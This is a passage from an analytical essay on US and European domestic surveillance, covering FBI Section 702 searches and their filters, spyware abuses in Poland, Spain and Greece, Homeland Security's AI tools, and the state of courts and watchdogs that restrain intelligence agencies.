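| 2024 | 5,518 (incomplete) |
| 2025 | 7,413 (incomplete) |

The 2021 figure comes from the Dayton Daily News, the 2022 figure from the government's fact sheet *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, and the rest from ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). The count includes each search term once, no matter how often staff search for it. An older method that counted repeats gave up to 3,394,053 searches for 2021, which is the number in most news stories.

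The 2021 total is less worrying than it looks because about 1.9 million of the 3.4 million searches came from one investigation into foreign hackers, according to a news agency report in Gephardt Daily, and used the names of possible victims. That still leaves about 1.5 million searches in a year, many of them accidental. Until mid-2021, the FBI's main search systems included Section 702 data unless the user opted out, so someone running a routine check on a name could search intercepted messages without knowing it.

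Other searches were deliberate and had no proper basis. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) lists searches for people arrested in the protests of summer 2020, suspects in the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign. Justice Department lawyers who audited the searches blamed many of the violations on staff who had fundamentally misunderstood the rules. Coyne and Hall describe methods brought home from wars, but in this case agents could already search the foreign data through a system they used every day.

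Several rule changes contributed to the fall since then. In 2021 the FBI changed its software so that users had to choose to include the data, and it began to require a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. In 2024 Congress required a supervisor's or lawyer's approval for every search for an American, and banned most searches that only look for evidence of ordinary crime. The inspector general found that the widespread violations appeared to have ended and that most of the remaining ones were clerical, such as typing errors. But the review covered only one year after the new law, and it relied on the Justice Department's own audits.

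Those audits had missed agents' use of an "advanced filter function" in one of their systems, which the department's lawyers learned about in August 2024. It let an agent open a foreign target's messages, see a list of everyone who had been in touch with the target, and pick out one person's messages. That person might be American, but the FBI did not treat this as a search. Nobody counted these searches, recorded a reason for them or had a lawyer approve them, as Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* explains. The FBI switched the tool off in early 2025.

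In March 2026 the court that supervises the programme reportedly found that the FBI had been using another such filter, and that the National Security Agency and the CIA had similar ones (Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), citing the New York Times and the Washington Post). Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) reports that the judge held that narrowing a foreigner's messages down to an American's counts as a search for that American, and told the agencies to redesign the tools. The opinion was still secret in late November, when the privacy group EPIC sued for its release.

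The government says the FBI's searches fell by 94 percent between 2022 and 2025. Most of the fall from 2021 to 2023 is probably real, because the changed software default and the rule on batches would have caused it. The true number of searches since 2024 is unknown, as is whether it is still falling. The official count rose by a third in 2025, which ODNI calls a slight increase.

The counts also provide some evidence in the agencies' favour. Of the terms used in 2025, 786 were meant to protect an American, such as a target of foreign hackers, and 3,934 concerned someone the FBI was already investigating. The bureau reports that it opened no criminal investigations of Americans outside national security based on this data in 2023, 2024 or 2025. If so, intelligence collected on foreigners has not become a general source of leads for the police, which was one of the critics' main fears. But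 the programme's purpose has widened. In 2024 Congress added drug trafficking to the subjects that count as foreign intelligence, and the court approved collection for that purpose in April 2025, after one refusal.

### Spyware in Poland, Spain and Greece

Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, can take over a phone and read everything on it. NSO sells it only to governments and says it is for fighting terrorism and serious crime. Predator, from a group of companies called Intellexa, does much the same. The European Parliament set up a committee of inquiry into such spyware in March 2022 and adopted its conclusions in June 2023.

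**Poland** is the worst of the three cases. Its anti-corruption bureau bought the spyware Pegasus in 2017, partly with money from a fund for victims of crime. In 2019 someone hacked Krzysztof Brejza's phone 33 times while he was running the main opposition party's election campaign, according to Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. State television broadcast doctored versions of his messages. The European Parliament concluded that spyware had been part of a system for watching the opposition and keeping the ruling party in power. After that party lost the 2023 election, the new justice minister told parliament that Polish agencies had used Pegasus on 578 people between 2017 and 2022. The total does not separate opponents of the government from suspected spies and criminals.

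In Spain, Citizen Lab found that the phones of at least 65 people connected with the Catalan independence movement had been targeted or infected with spyware. The head of the intelligence service told a closed parliamentary committee that her agency had spied on 18 of them with a judge's permission, and the government dismissed her soon afterwards. The national ombudsman found that those 18 cases had followed the law, but nobody has officially explained the other 47.

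In Greece, the intelligence service wiretapped the journalist Thanasis Koukakis and the opposition leader Nikos Androulakis. Unknown operators also targeted both men's phones with Predator spyware and infected Koukakis's. The head of the service and the prime minister's chief aide resigned in August 2022. The government denied ever buying or using Predator, and in 2024 a Supreme Court prosecutor concluded that there was no evidence against the state agencies. The European inquiry thought that spyware in Greece was used case by case for political and financial ends, not as part of a plan for authoritarian rule.

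These cases show that elected governments in the European Union have used, or probably used, very intrusive tools against rivals. They are weaker evidence that tools bought for foreign threats come to be used at home, because Poland's buyer was a domestic agency from the start and Spain's intelligence service regards threats to the country's unity as part of its job. Instead, the meaning of "national security" widened to include political opponents.

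Polish voters removed their government, though for many reasons besides Pegasus, while Greek voters re-elected theirs ten months after the resignations. Poland's use of Pegasus had already collapsed before the election, from 162 people targeted in 2021 to nine in 2022, after NSO reportedly ended the country's licence. Ending the licence worked, perhaps because few other companies sold anything as good and Israel's government controlled the exports.

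### Homeland Security in 2025 and 2026

Congress created the US Department of Homeland Security after the attacks of 2001, mainly to keep foreign terrorists out. The department includes Customs and Border Protection (CBP) and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Congress gave it about $165 billion in the 2025 tax-and-spending law, much of which it can spend over several years. Salon's *US government ramps up mass surveillance with help of AI tech*, by the privacy lawyer Anne Toomey McKenna, puts ICE's part at about $86 billion. Most of the $165 billion pays for detention, border barriers and staff, but even a small share buys a lot of software.

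McKenna lists contracts for automated surveillance in airports, adapters that turn agents' phones into biometric scanners, and a platform that uses emergency call data to predict where incidents will happen. The department has also spent millions on software that detects emotion in people's online posts.

Since the department has always worked inside the country, its use of AI there proves little. A better test is whether tools for checking foreigners at the border now reach citizens elsewhere, and some do:

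- **Faces.** In June 2025 the news site 404 Media revealed that ICE officers were using an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people in the street. It relies on face recognition that CBP had used on travellers. Illinois said in a lawsuit in January 2026 that officers had used it more than 100,000 times. Citizens' faces go into the system too, because an officer can't tell who is a citizen before scanning.
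- **Aircraft.** In June 2025 CBP flew large surveillance drones, which it normally uses to patrol the border, over protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles.
- **Spyware.** In August 2025 ICE revived a $2 million contract with Paragon, a competitor of NSO, that the Biden administration had paused.
- **Phone locations.** The department's inspector general found in 2023 that ICE and CBP had bought location data without the privacy reviews that the law required. ICE said it had stopped, then bought a new location tool in autumn 2025.

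The Department of Homeland Security's most direct action against critics did not need AI. It has sent hundreds of subpoenas to Google, Meta, Reddit and Discord for the names and contact details behind accounts, including some that criticise ICE. It can issue these without a judge's approval. In 2017 it tried to unmask a Twitter account critical of its immigration work by using a power meant for inspecting import records, and withdrew the demand when Twitter sued. Nobody has shown publicly that agents now use their emotion-detecting software to find accounts to subpoena, but if they do, AI is making an old abuse much easier.

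The FBI has moved in the same direction. Then-director Christopher Wray told senators in March 2023 that the bureau had bought location data in the past but was no longer doing so. His successor, Kash Patel, confirmed on 18 March 2026 that it was buying Americans' data, including location histories. An agency can stop such purchases for years and then resume them without any change in the law.

### Democracies that stayed free under threat

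The Cold War did not turn the United States into a garrison state, so outside threats do not reliably have that effect on democracies. The political scientist Aaron Friedberg argues in *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000) that Americans' suspicion of central power prevented it by limiting taxes, conscription and government control of industry. Military spending fell from about 14 percent of national income in 1953 to about 5 percent in the late 1970s, and the draft ended in 1973. But the abuses the Church Committee documented happened in the same period, so a country can avoid becoming the garrison state Lasswell described and still have agencies that spy on protesters.

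Britain's experience in the Second World War supports the optimists. Parliament postponed the general election for five years, and the government detained more than a thousand people without trial. Britain held the election in 1945, and Winston Churchill lost. Compulsory identity cards lasted longer. The police were still asking for them in 1950, when Clarence Willcock, a motorist, refused to show his. The judges who heard his appeal criticised the practice, and the government abolished the cards in 1952.

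A country can preserve most people's freedoms while a minority loses theirs. During World War II, the United States held its elections on time but interned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them citizens. Census Bureau figures helped the Army find where they lived.

South Korea and Taiwan are better evidence against Lasswell than either. Both became democracies in the late 1980s and 1990s while still under a serious threat of invasion.

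Agencies also sometimes give up domestic tools. After Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, Congress replaced the programme in 2015 with a narrower one, which the agency shut down in 2019. According to the government's privacy watchdog, the narrower programme had cost about $100 million and had only twice given the FBI information it did not already have.

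Research across many countries has produced mixed results. Steven Poe and Neal Tate (1994) studied killings, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment in 153 countries in the 1980s. Governments repressed more when they were at war, especially in a civil war, and democracies repressed less than other governments. James Piazza and James Walsh (2009) found that governments hit by international terrorism carried out more killings and disappearances, but found no clear effect on torture, political imprisonment or freedom of speech and assembly. Marc Hutchison and Douglas Gibler (2007) found that people in countries with threatened borders were less willing to let groups they disliked speak and organise.

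Threats seem to push governments towards repression, and democracy pushes the other way. But these studies measure violence, formal restrictions and opinions, so they would miss a secret index of 300,000 names or the hacking of an opposition politician's phone. They are good evidence that democracies under threat seldom become dictatorships, but they provide almost no evidence about surveillance.

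### What scandals leave out

Decisions not to misuse a tool usually leave no record, whereas abuses leave victims, leakers and documents. One well-known exception is FBI director J. Edgar Hoover's objection to the Huston Plan of July 1970, a White House proposal to expand break-ins, mail opening and wiretaps against domestic radicals. President Nixon approved the plan, then withdrew it within days after Hoover objected. Hoover was protecting his bureau at least as much as anyone's rights. Historians know about his refusal because the Church Committee was looking for abuses, and the committee also found that the agencies went on doing some of what the plan proposed.

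Secrecy causes the opposite error, since some abuses never come out. Known cases therefore show the minimum number of times these tools have been used at home, not the rate. NSO told the European Parliament that it had sold Pegasus to 14 EU governments and had ended contracts with two. Investigators found strong signs of abuse in only a few of those countries. The other buyers may have behaved well or hidden their abuses better, and they have published too little for anyone to tell.

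The FBI's figures are more useful than any scandal because they include ordinary searches. The bureau's own audits found that 82 percent of sampled searches followed the rules before the changes of 2021 and 96 percent did afterwards, which is a large improvement. At a 4 percent failure rate, nearly 4,800 of the 119,383 terms searched in 2022 would have been improper, and the inspector general reports several thousand improper ones that year and the next. When staff use a search tool often enough, thousands of people a year can be searched for improperly even though staff almost always follow the rules.

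### What AI adds

Most of the abuses above needed no AI. Clerks opened the letters, and the FBI looked up the campaign's donors by typing in a list. Agencies turned tools meant for foreign threats on people at home long before AI, so giving up AI would not prevent it.

AI mainly changes the amount of work surveillance takes, as Guariglia pointed out. The CIA needed 20 years to open a quarter of a million letters, and National Security Agency analysts read about 150,000 telegrams a month in the last years of the telegram programme. At 100 words each, a month's telegrams come to 15 million words, which a cheap language model can now read for well under $100.

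Lower costs may also remove reasons to end a surveillance program. The National Security Agency dropped its phone records program because it produced too little to justify the cost. A model that combined the records with location data and social media posts might have produced more, or appeared to. This is speculation, but some past restraint may have come from poor results. If so, better tools would weaken it.

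The FBI's filter was ordinary software, and the rules were not applied to it because clicking a name in a list did not look like typing one into a search box. A language model can likewise find an American's messages without anyone typing a name. The judge's reasoning about filters seems to cover any request that narrows a foreigner's messages down to an American's, whatever tool is used. But the Justice Department's lawyers took months to decide whether a simple filter counted as a search, and the agencies will regularly buy new AI tools.

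Mobile Fortify, a face recognition app, is the clearest case so far of AI making something new possible at home. It lets officers identify a silent stranger on the street, which they couldn't do without face recognition. Officers used it more than 100,000 times in about the first half-year. That is a faster spread than anything in the Church Committee's report, though nobody knows how many scans led to a wrongful arrest or to a file on a protester.

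### How to get a rate instead of a list

Researchers could track the tools instead of starting from scandals. Homeland Security publishes a yearly inventory of its AI uses. Researchers could take every system in the 2025 inventory that was meant for borders or foreigners and check each year until 2035 whether the department had used it on citizens, for what, and under whose authority. If the department had used only a few on citizens, Amodei's immune system would be a fair description. If it had used a third or more, Congress ought to assume that when it pays for a foreign tool, it is also paying for a domestic one. Inspectors could do the same for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies only if those agencies kept similar lists, at least in secret.

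For Section 702, the agencies could count filter searches and questions put to AI models along with searches for typed names, and have outsiders check a random sample. A total that stayed below 10,000 would show that the fall since 2021 was real. If the total were in the hundreds of thousands, most of the fall in the official count would have come from searches moving to tools that nobody counted.

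Each of the 14 European buyers of Pegasus could give a panel of judges a random sample of its targets' files. Poland has already published yearly totals without obvious harm. Its total of 578 doesn't show how many people were targeted for their politics, but a sample would let the judges estimate that.

Measuring AI's own effect requires a comparison over time. The FBI could introduce an AI assistant in half of its field offices first. An inspector could then compare how many Americans each group of offices searched for or opened files on in the following year, and how many of those cases led to a charge. More files without more charges in the offices with AI would mean that the assistant was mainly widening surveillance. If both groups opened about as many files and the offices with AI closed weak cases sooner, the agencies would have their first good evidence that better analysis can narrow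 surveillance.

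## Whether courts, legislatures and watchdogs can restrain the agencies

Most of the American abuses that came to light ended because a judge, a congressional committee or a government lawyer found out about them and had the power to act. Judges, committees and government lawyers still have most of those powers. Their ability to restrain agencies that use AI depends on whether the rules still work when software does the reading, and on whether the people who enforce those rules can keep their jobs.

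### The Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and usually requires a warrant, which a judge grants only on probable cause. Supreme Court rulings have left two large gaps in this protection. In the 1970s the Court held that people who give information to a bank or a telephone company take the risk that the company will pass it to the government. In 1983 it held that a driver on a public road cannot expect his route to be private.

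The Supreme Court narrowed the gap for company records in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). The FBI had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's phone locations from phone companies without a warrant. The justices held, by five votes to four, that the police generally need a warrant for a week or more of such records. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the police could never have followed everyone for years because it would have cost too much. Guariglia makes the same point about AI.

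A federal appeals court extended this reasoning to public spaces in 2021. Baltimore's police had hired a company to photograph most of the city from planes during the day. People appeared only as dots, but the court held that the police needed a warrant because they could work out who people were by combining the pictures with other data. The two rulings support a good argument that using AI to build someone's political profile is a search, even if every fact in it was public or for sale.

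Agencies do not accept that *Carpenter* requires a warrant for data they buy. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that it did not think it needed one for purchases from data brokers. Government lawyers generally distinguish between forcing a company to hand over records and paying for them.

Getting the question before a judge is also hard. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 by lawyers, journalists and human rights groups because they could not show that the government had intercepted their messages, something only the government knew. Carpenter could object because prosecutors used his phone records at his trial, but someone whose profile never reaches a courtroom will probably never learn that it exists. Courts are slow, too. Carpenter's records dated from 2010 and 2011, seven years before the ruling, while a frontier model can be out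 of date within months.

### What Congress did when Section 702 came due

Section 702 replaces individual warrants with a yearly approval. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, reviews the agencies' rules for choosing targets, searching the data and protecting Americans, but it does not decide whom the National Security Agency targets. Three federal appeals courts have held that incidental collection under this system needs no warrant.

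The law is less settled on searching the collected messages for information about an American. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) discusses a December 2024 ruling by a federal judge in Brooklyn that the FBI should have had a warrant for some of its searches about Agron Hasbajrami, a US resident convicted in a terrorism case. The ruling came 13 years after his 2011 arrest and did not help him, because the judge let the evidence stand on the grounds that the agents had acted in good faith.

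Congress has always authorised Section 702 for a few years at a time, which forces its members to reconsider the programme. The law was due to expire in April 2026, but Congress postponed the deadline to 12 June. A week before that, seven Republicans in the Senate joined Democrats to block a longer renewal (CBS News, *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears*, 2026). The House then failed to pass a short extension and left for a recess (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026). The law expired on 12 June. Just Security attributes the lapse to some lawmakers' concerns about an intelligence appointment and to long-standing disagreement over reform.

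Collection under Section 702 continued because the surveillance court had approved another year of it on 17 March. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that an approval already in force outlasts the law. Companies must therefore hand over the messages until the approval ends in March 2027. After that, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Many of the nearly 350,000 current targets would probably not meet that standard, and no court could hear so many applications.

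So Congress can refuse the agencies a power they badly want, which many of their critics doubted. But it did so by failing to agree, and it set no new limits on AI or anything else. The episode also showed how the executive might get round a refusal. Six days before the law expired, the Republican chairs of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio in a letter to have the agencies draft an executive order, "if necessary", to fill the gap. It is doubtful how far such an order could lawfully go, but President Bush's secret wiretapping after 2001 went ahead despite similar doubts.

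In November the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the head of the CIA asked Congress to restore FISA Section 702. Senator Mike Rounds wanted to attach it to the annual defence bill before the newly elected Democratic-majority Congress took over (Baratta, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026)). Jim Himes, the Democrat in line to chair the House intelligence committee, also favoured acting quickly, because he expected the next Congress to pass "a very different 702". More than 25 civil society groups objected to using the defence bill this way (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026)). Congress had not settled the matter by mid-November.

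### Executive Order 12333

Most intelligence collection abroad is not subject to renewal by Congress or review by the surveillance court. Section 702 requires a particular foreign target, but Executive Order 12333 also permits *bulk collection*, in which an agency takes a whole stream of data without choosing individual targets. Under one such programme, the National Security Agency recorded almost every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days. According to Just Security, collection under the order almost certainly far exceeds collection under Section 702.

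The order comes with minimisation rules, which limit what agencies may keep and share about Americans. They resemble the Section 702 rules, but they are looser and differ between agencies, and the executive writes and supervises them itself. An FBI agent needs only a "valid purpose" to search this data for information about an American.

President Biden tightened the rules for all electronic spying with a 2022 executive order that lists 12 permitted objectives and four forbidden ones, including suppressing dissent. But any president can withdraw an executive order, and the Trump administration has already rescinded Biden's framework for AI in national security.

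### Soldiers and police work

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce the law at home, unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. The main exception is the Insurrection Act, which lets a president send troops to put down a rebellion or enforce federal law and largely leaves the decision to him. President George H. W. Bush used it during the Los Angeles riots of 1992. The ban does not cover the National Guard while it is under a governor's command. The Justice Department has long held that it does not cover the Guard in Washington, DC, either, even though the president commands that force.

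Courts have recently enforced limits on the domestic use of troops. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the administration had broken the Posse Comitatus Act in Los Angeles, where troops had set up roadblocks and controlled crowds, though an appeals court suspended his order. In December the Supreme Court refused to let President Trump deploy the National Guard in Chicago while a lawsuit continued.

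AI weakens the Posse Comitatus Act by letting the military help police without sending soldiers. Judges have mostly read the Act as a ban on soldiers taking a direct part in searches, seizures and arrests. During the siege of Wounded Knee in 1973, the Army lent the FBI equipment and advice, and some courts found this lawful. Another statute lets the armed forces share information they collect in their normal work with police. An Army AI model that combined phone locations and camera footage and sent police a list of names would therefore have a good chance of being lawful, although it might do more to control a protest than a line of soldiers.

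The Act also doesn't apply to civilian agencies. That mattered less when only an army had enough people to occupy a city. If a few operators can run hundreds of drones, Homeland Security could use civilian staff to do what once took a division, and no court would have to decide whether those staff were soldiers.

### Why the rules loosen when a model reads everything

The rules on searching, masking and deletion all depend on a human reader. One person's messages show how they could fail one after another.

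Suppose a woman who runs a food charity in Michigan writes to her cousin in Jordan. He works in a ministry, and the National Security Agency has made him a target. She mentions a protest march she is helping to plan and says her brother pays his builders in cash to avoid tax.

1. **Collection.** The agency takes her messages lawfully, as incidental collection. Choosing targets used to take analysts' time, which limited how many foreigners they followed. A model can propose far more, and each new target brings in more Americans.
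2. **Searching.** An FBI agent who wants her messages has to enter her name, write down why the search should find foreign intelligence, and get approval. An analyst who asks a model what worries the cousin's contacts has named no American. The model reads her messages and reports the march, and the software records no search for her.
3. **Evidence of crime.** Agencies may keep and pass on evidence of a crime that they come across. An analyst who reads a small part of the store seldom comes across any. A model that reads all of it could notice every brother who avoids tax, so a narrow exception could become a regular source of leads. Congress banned most FBI searches made only to find evidence of crime, but this search had another purpose.
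4. **Reporting.** The finished report calls her "USP1". It also mentions a food charity and a cousin in a Jordanian ministry, which may be enough for a second model to name her without a request that anyone would record.
5. **Deletion.** The five-year limit applies to messages that nobody has reviewed. If an agency counts reading by a model as review, and marks her messages as possibly useful, it can keep them much longer.

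The agencies have not disclosed whether any of this happens. If the surveillance court has ruled on it, the ruling is secret.

The test for searching Section 702 data is strict on paper. According to the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), by staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a small federal watchdog, the searcher must intend to find foreign intelligence, have specific facts that make finding it likely, and word the search so that it does not bring up much else. Someone who asks a model to read everything can easily meet the first requirement. The third ought to stop them, because a model that reads all the data looks at far more than it needs. But an agency could argue that the model has retrieved only what it puts in its answer.

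AI agents would also make searches harder to audit. Each week, seven people at the FBI review every search for an American. There were 7,413 such searches in 2025, or about 20 a week for each reviewer. AI agents tend to run one search after another. If an assistant made 50 searches for every one that a person makes now, and the software recorded them all, each reviewer would face about 1,000 a week. The FBI would then need an AI model to audit the searches. It was already short of resources in May 2025, when the intelligence director's office concluded that near-real-time monitoring of searches could not be built within a year.

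A supervisor who does check a model's answer may not be able to tell where it came from. Intelligence directives require analysts to identify their sources and say how reliable each one is, but a model draws on its training as well as on the messages, and may answer the same question differently next time. Models can be set up to cite the documents they use, which would help, though Just Security notes that nobody has shown how well this works on intelligence data.

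These problems could be fixed. An agency could treat a model's retrieval of an American's messages as a search for that person, and record it. The surveillance court reportedly took a similar approach to filters, ruling that picking out an American's messages is a search. But the software would have to recognise that the woman in Michigan is American, and her email address and the language she writes in will not always show it.

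### The condition of the watchdogs

The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) is the only independent body whose main job is to check counterterrorism programmes for their effect on privacy. It should have five members from both parties, and it needs three to do official business. In January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democratic members, one of whom was about to leave anyway. Only Beth Williams, a Republican, remained. Without three members, the board cannot open or close projects, though staff can continue work that an earlier board approved (The Record, a cybersecurity news site). It therefore cannot open a new inquiry into how agencies use language models.

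Two of the removed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. Judge Reggie Walton ordered their reinstatement in May 2025, reasoning that members whom the president could dismiss at will would depend on the official they were supposed to watch. The D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended his order in July. It then waited for the Supreme Court to decide a similar case about the Federal Trade Commission, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025). Two of the three judges on the appeals panel, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, later upheld the label on Anthropic.

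That decision came on 29 June 2026. The justices held, by six votes to three, that Congress may not stop a president from firing the commission's members without cause, and overruled a precedent from 1935 (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). This leaves LeBlanc and Felten few ways to win, since the law that created their board does not even mention protection from removal. James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, still urged the court in November to side with them.

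In January 2025 President Trump fired about 17 inspectors general, who investigate departments from the inside, including the Pentagon's. He did not give Congress the 30 days' notice and the reasons that the law requires. A judge ruled in September that the firings were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general, because Trump could give notice and fire them again. That month Hegseth announced that the Pentagon's inspector general would no longer act on anonymous complaints, which are the safest kind for a junior analyst to make. In August 2026 the Senate confirmed a group of oversight officials, but several will lead agencies that the administration has "downsized or otherwise weakened" (Newhouse, 2026, *Key oversight and federal workforce nominees confirmed by Senate*). Some oversight has continued. The Justice Department's inspector general published a review of the FBI's searches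 in October 2025, though its findings were largely favourable to the bureau.

DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Senate confirms Clayton as Trump's next intelligence director* that the office of the director of national intelligence, which helps audit the agencies, went through repeated staff cuts in 2026 under an acting director, Bill Pulte.

The congressional intelligence committees can see classified programmes but cannot easily disclose them. In April the Senate committee's Republican and Democratic leaders asked the administration to publish the surveillance court's March ruling within 15 days, but it did not. The public knows about the judge's objections only because people with access told reporters (The American Prospect, 2026). Some committee members are also close to the agencies they oversee, including Himes, whom Baratta calls the agencies' strongest ally in Congress.

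Of these checks, the surveillance court is in the best condition. Its judges have life tenure, so no president can fire them. In February 2025 they refused the government's first plan for collecting intelligence on drug trafficking, and in April they approved it only with a stricter standard for using information about Americans. Since 2024, an independent lawyer who can argue against the government has had to take part in each yearly approval. One such lawyer's objections led the court to limit what the National Security Agency may reveal about Americans when it checks foreign travellers.

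But the court learns mostly what government lawyers tell it. The FBI's filter for picking out one person's messages had existed for ten years before the Justice Department's lawyers noticed it in 2024. The court's authority also depends on Section 702. If the law is gone for good and the agencies move the same work to Executive Order 12333, the judges will have no say in it.

### Germany, Britain and the European Union

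Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has dealt most directly with software that analyzes data in bulk. Police in the state of Hesse used a Palantir system to connect their databases, and Hamburg had passed a law to allow something similar. On 16 February 2023, the court held that both states' laws were unconstitutional. It reasoned that combining data intrudes on privacy again, beyond the original collection, because it can produce knowledge about people that no single file contains. The more data the police combine and the more powerful the method, the stronger their reason must be. For the most far-reaching analysis, they need at least a specific, identifiable danger to something as important as life or liberty.

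American law lacks almost exactly this principle, and mostly lets agencies run any kind of analysis on data they hold lawfully. The judgment did not end police use of such software. Hesse rewrote its law, and Bavaria has since adopted Palantir software as well, which civil-liberties lawyers are challenging in the same court. The judgment concerned police forces rather than spies, but in 2020 the court held that the constitution also protects foreigners abroad from surveillance by Germany's foreign intelligence service. Parliament responded by creating an independent council to approve and review that surveillance.

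Britain relies on the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, to oversee its agencies. Under a 2016 law, a minister signs the most intrusive surveillance warrants and one of the commissioner's judges must then approve them. The law also covers *bulk personal datasets*, files about many people, most of whom are of no interest to the agencies. An intelligence agency needs a warrant to keep and examine such a file, even one bought from a company, so it could not buy a nation's phone locations on its own authority, as American agencies do. Parliament loosened this rule in 2024 for data in which people can expect little privacy, such as public records. The agencies had wanted easier access to such data, partly to train AI.

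A British prime minister cannot dismiss the commissioner without the agreement of both houses of Parliament, except in cases such as a criminal conviction. This protection is stronger than any PCLOB has, though governments usually control the House of Commons. The British system shares the surveillance court's weakness. MI5, the domestic security service, kept data in breach of its safeguards for years before it properly informed the commissioner in 2019, and a tribunal ruled in 2023 that it had acted unlawfully.

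The European Union's AI Act forbids some of the practices that American critics fear, including predicting crimes from a person's profile alone and building face databases by scraping the internet. But the Act does not apply to AI that a government uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. If the police use the same system against ordinary crime, the Act applies. Governments therefore have an incentive to call as much as possible national security, which was partly at issue in Spain's and Poland's spyware cases. The EU's Court of Justice has resisted this, holding in 2020 that a government cannot escape EU privacy law merely by citing national security when it orders phone companies to store or hand over data.

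### Whether the checks have worked

Defenders of the American system have a good recent argument. *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog run mostly by law professors, argues that the PCLOB report leaves little doubt that the 2024 reforms are being carried out in good faith. The FBI followed the rules in 98.5 percent of its searches for Americans in the first months after the new law. Each such search is now reviewed once beforehand and twice afterwards. Staff who break the rules lose access until they retrain, and office leaders' bonuses depend partly on compliance. When government lawyers discovered the FBI's filter, they told the court, and the redesigned version logs each use as a search.

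Defenders can also argue that the programme is badly suited to political spying. Section 702 captures an American's messages only when they are exchanged with a foreign target, and the FBI can read unprocessed messages from only about 3 percent of targets. In 2014 the full, bipartisan PCLOB unanimously called the programme a "relatively poor vehicle to repress domestic dissent". Its staff worry that agents now search too little because they are tired of audits and afraid of making a mistake. The programme also supplied information for 63 percent of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing in 2025. Even Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate's intelligence committee, said the country could not go without the law for six months (Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026)).

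Some of this evidence is weaker than it sounds. The 98.5 percent covers only logged searches, and the filter logged nothing in those months. The staff think the filter did little harm because it almost always showed agents part of what an earlier search had already returned. That reasoning would excuse every search of lawfully collected messages, since each one shows part of what the government already has. Searches for politicians, journalists, religious groups and other sensitive subjects rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. The report does not address the newer filters that the court objected to two weeks before the report appeared. It never went to a vote because the board had only one member. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) notes that it is unusual for this watchdog to worry about too few searches.

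Critics answer that these checks depend on leaders accepting them. The Brennan Center concludes from the filters that the FBI and the Justice Department cannot police themselves. In March 2026 a judge ordered the FBI to release records of its failures to follow the rules, and the Cato Institute (2026) accused the bureau of stalling while Congress prepared to vote. The critics' strongest point is that a president can weaken the checks with little need to defy anyone. He can leave the board without a quorum, replace inspectors after 30 days' notice and rewrite the rules under Executive Order 12333. The Supreme Court has also confirmed his power over much of the federal staff.

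Both sides are partly right, because they are looking at different programmes. The agencies changed their behaviour, though it took years, where software recorded each search and someone the president could not fire read the records. Both conditions held for typed searches under Section 702, but not for data-broker purchases or collection under Executive Order 12333, where an agency could most easily use an AI model.

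### What would settle the question

The surveillance court's approval of Section 702 collection runs out on 17 March 2027. If Congress has not renewed the law by then, and the agencies stop collecting or apply for individual orders, the defenders will have strong evidence that a statute can bind the agencies. If a president instead continues the programme by executive order, the critics will have been right on this, the most important point.

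Inspectors could test whether the minimisation rules still work when analysts use AI, before any scandal occurs. They could copy part of the Section 702 database, add invented messages from several hundred fictional Americans, and have analysts ask a model ordinary foreign-intelligence questions. They would then count how many of the fictional people appeared in the answers, and for how many of those the software logged a search for an American. If 200 appeared and the software logged searches for 190 of them, the rules would still be working fairly well, but if it logged searches for only five, the rules would protect almost nobody.

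Historians and lawyers could also list every known breach of the surveillance rules since the Church Committee's time, noting when each began and ended and who first noticed it. If the agencies' own lawyers or the court caught most breaches within a year or two, these checks work better than their reputation suggests. The filter ran for ten years and the telegram programme for 30, but both are among the best-known cases and may not be typical.

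Britain's intelligence watchdog, a commissioner whom no prime minister can remove acting alone, inspects the agencies every year and publishes their errors. If the commissioner starts reporting misuse of language models while American watchdogs report none, the most likely explanation is that nobody in Washington with the power to investigate is doing so.

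## Whether limits at home weaken defence abroad

Any American legislator who wants to restrain the security agencies will hear that China does not restrain its own. Amodei assumes that democracies can accept limits at home that their rivals lack without weakening their defence abroad. If he is right, there is much less conflict between protecting people from foreign powers and protecting them from their own government.

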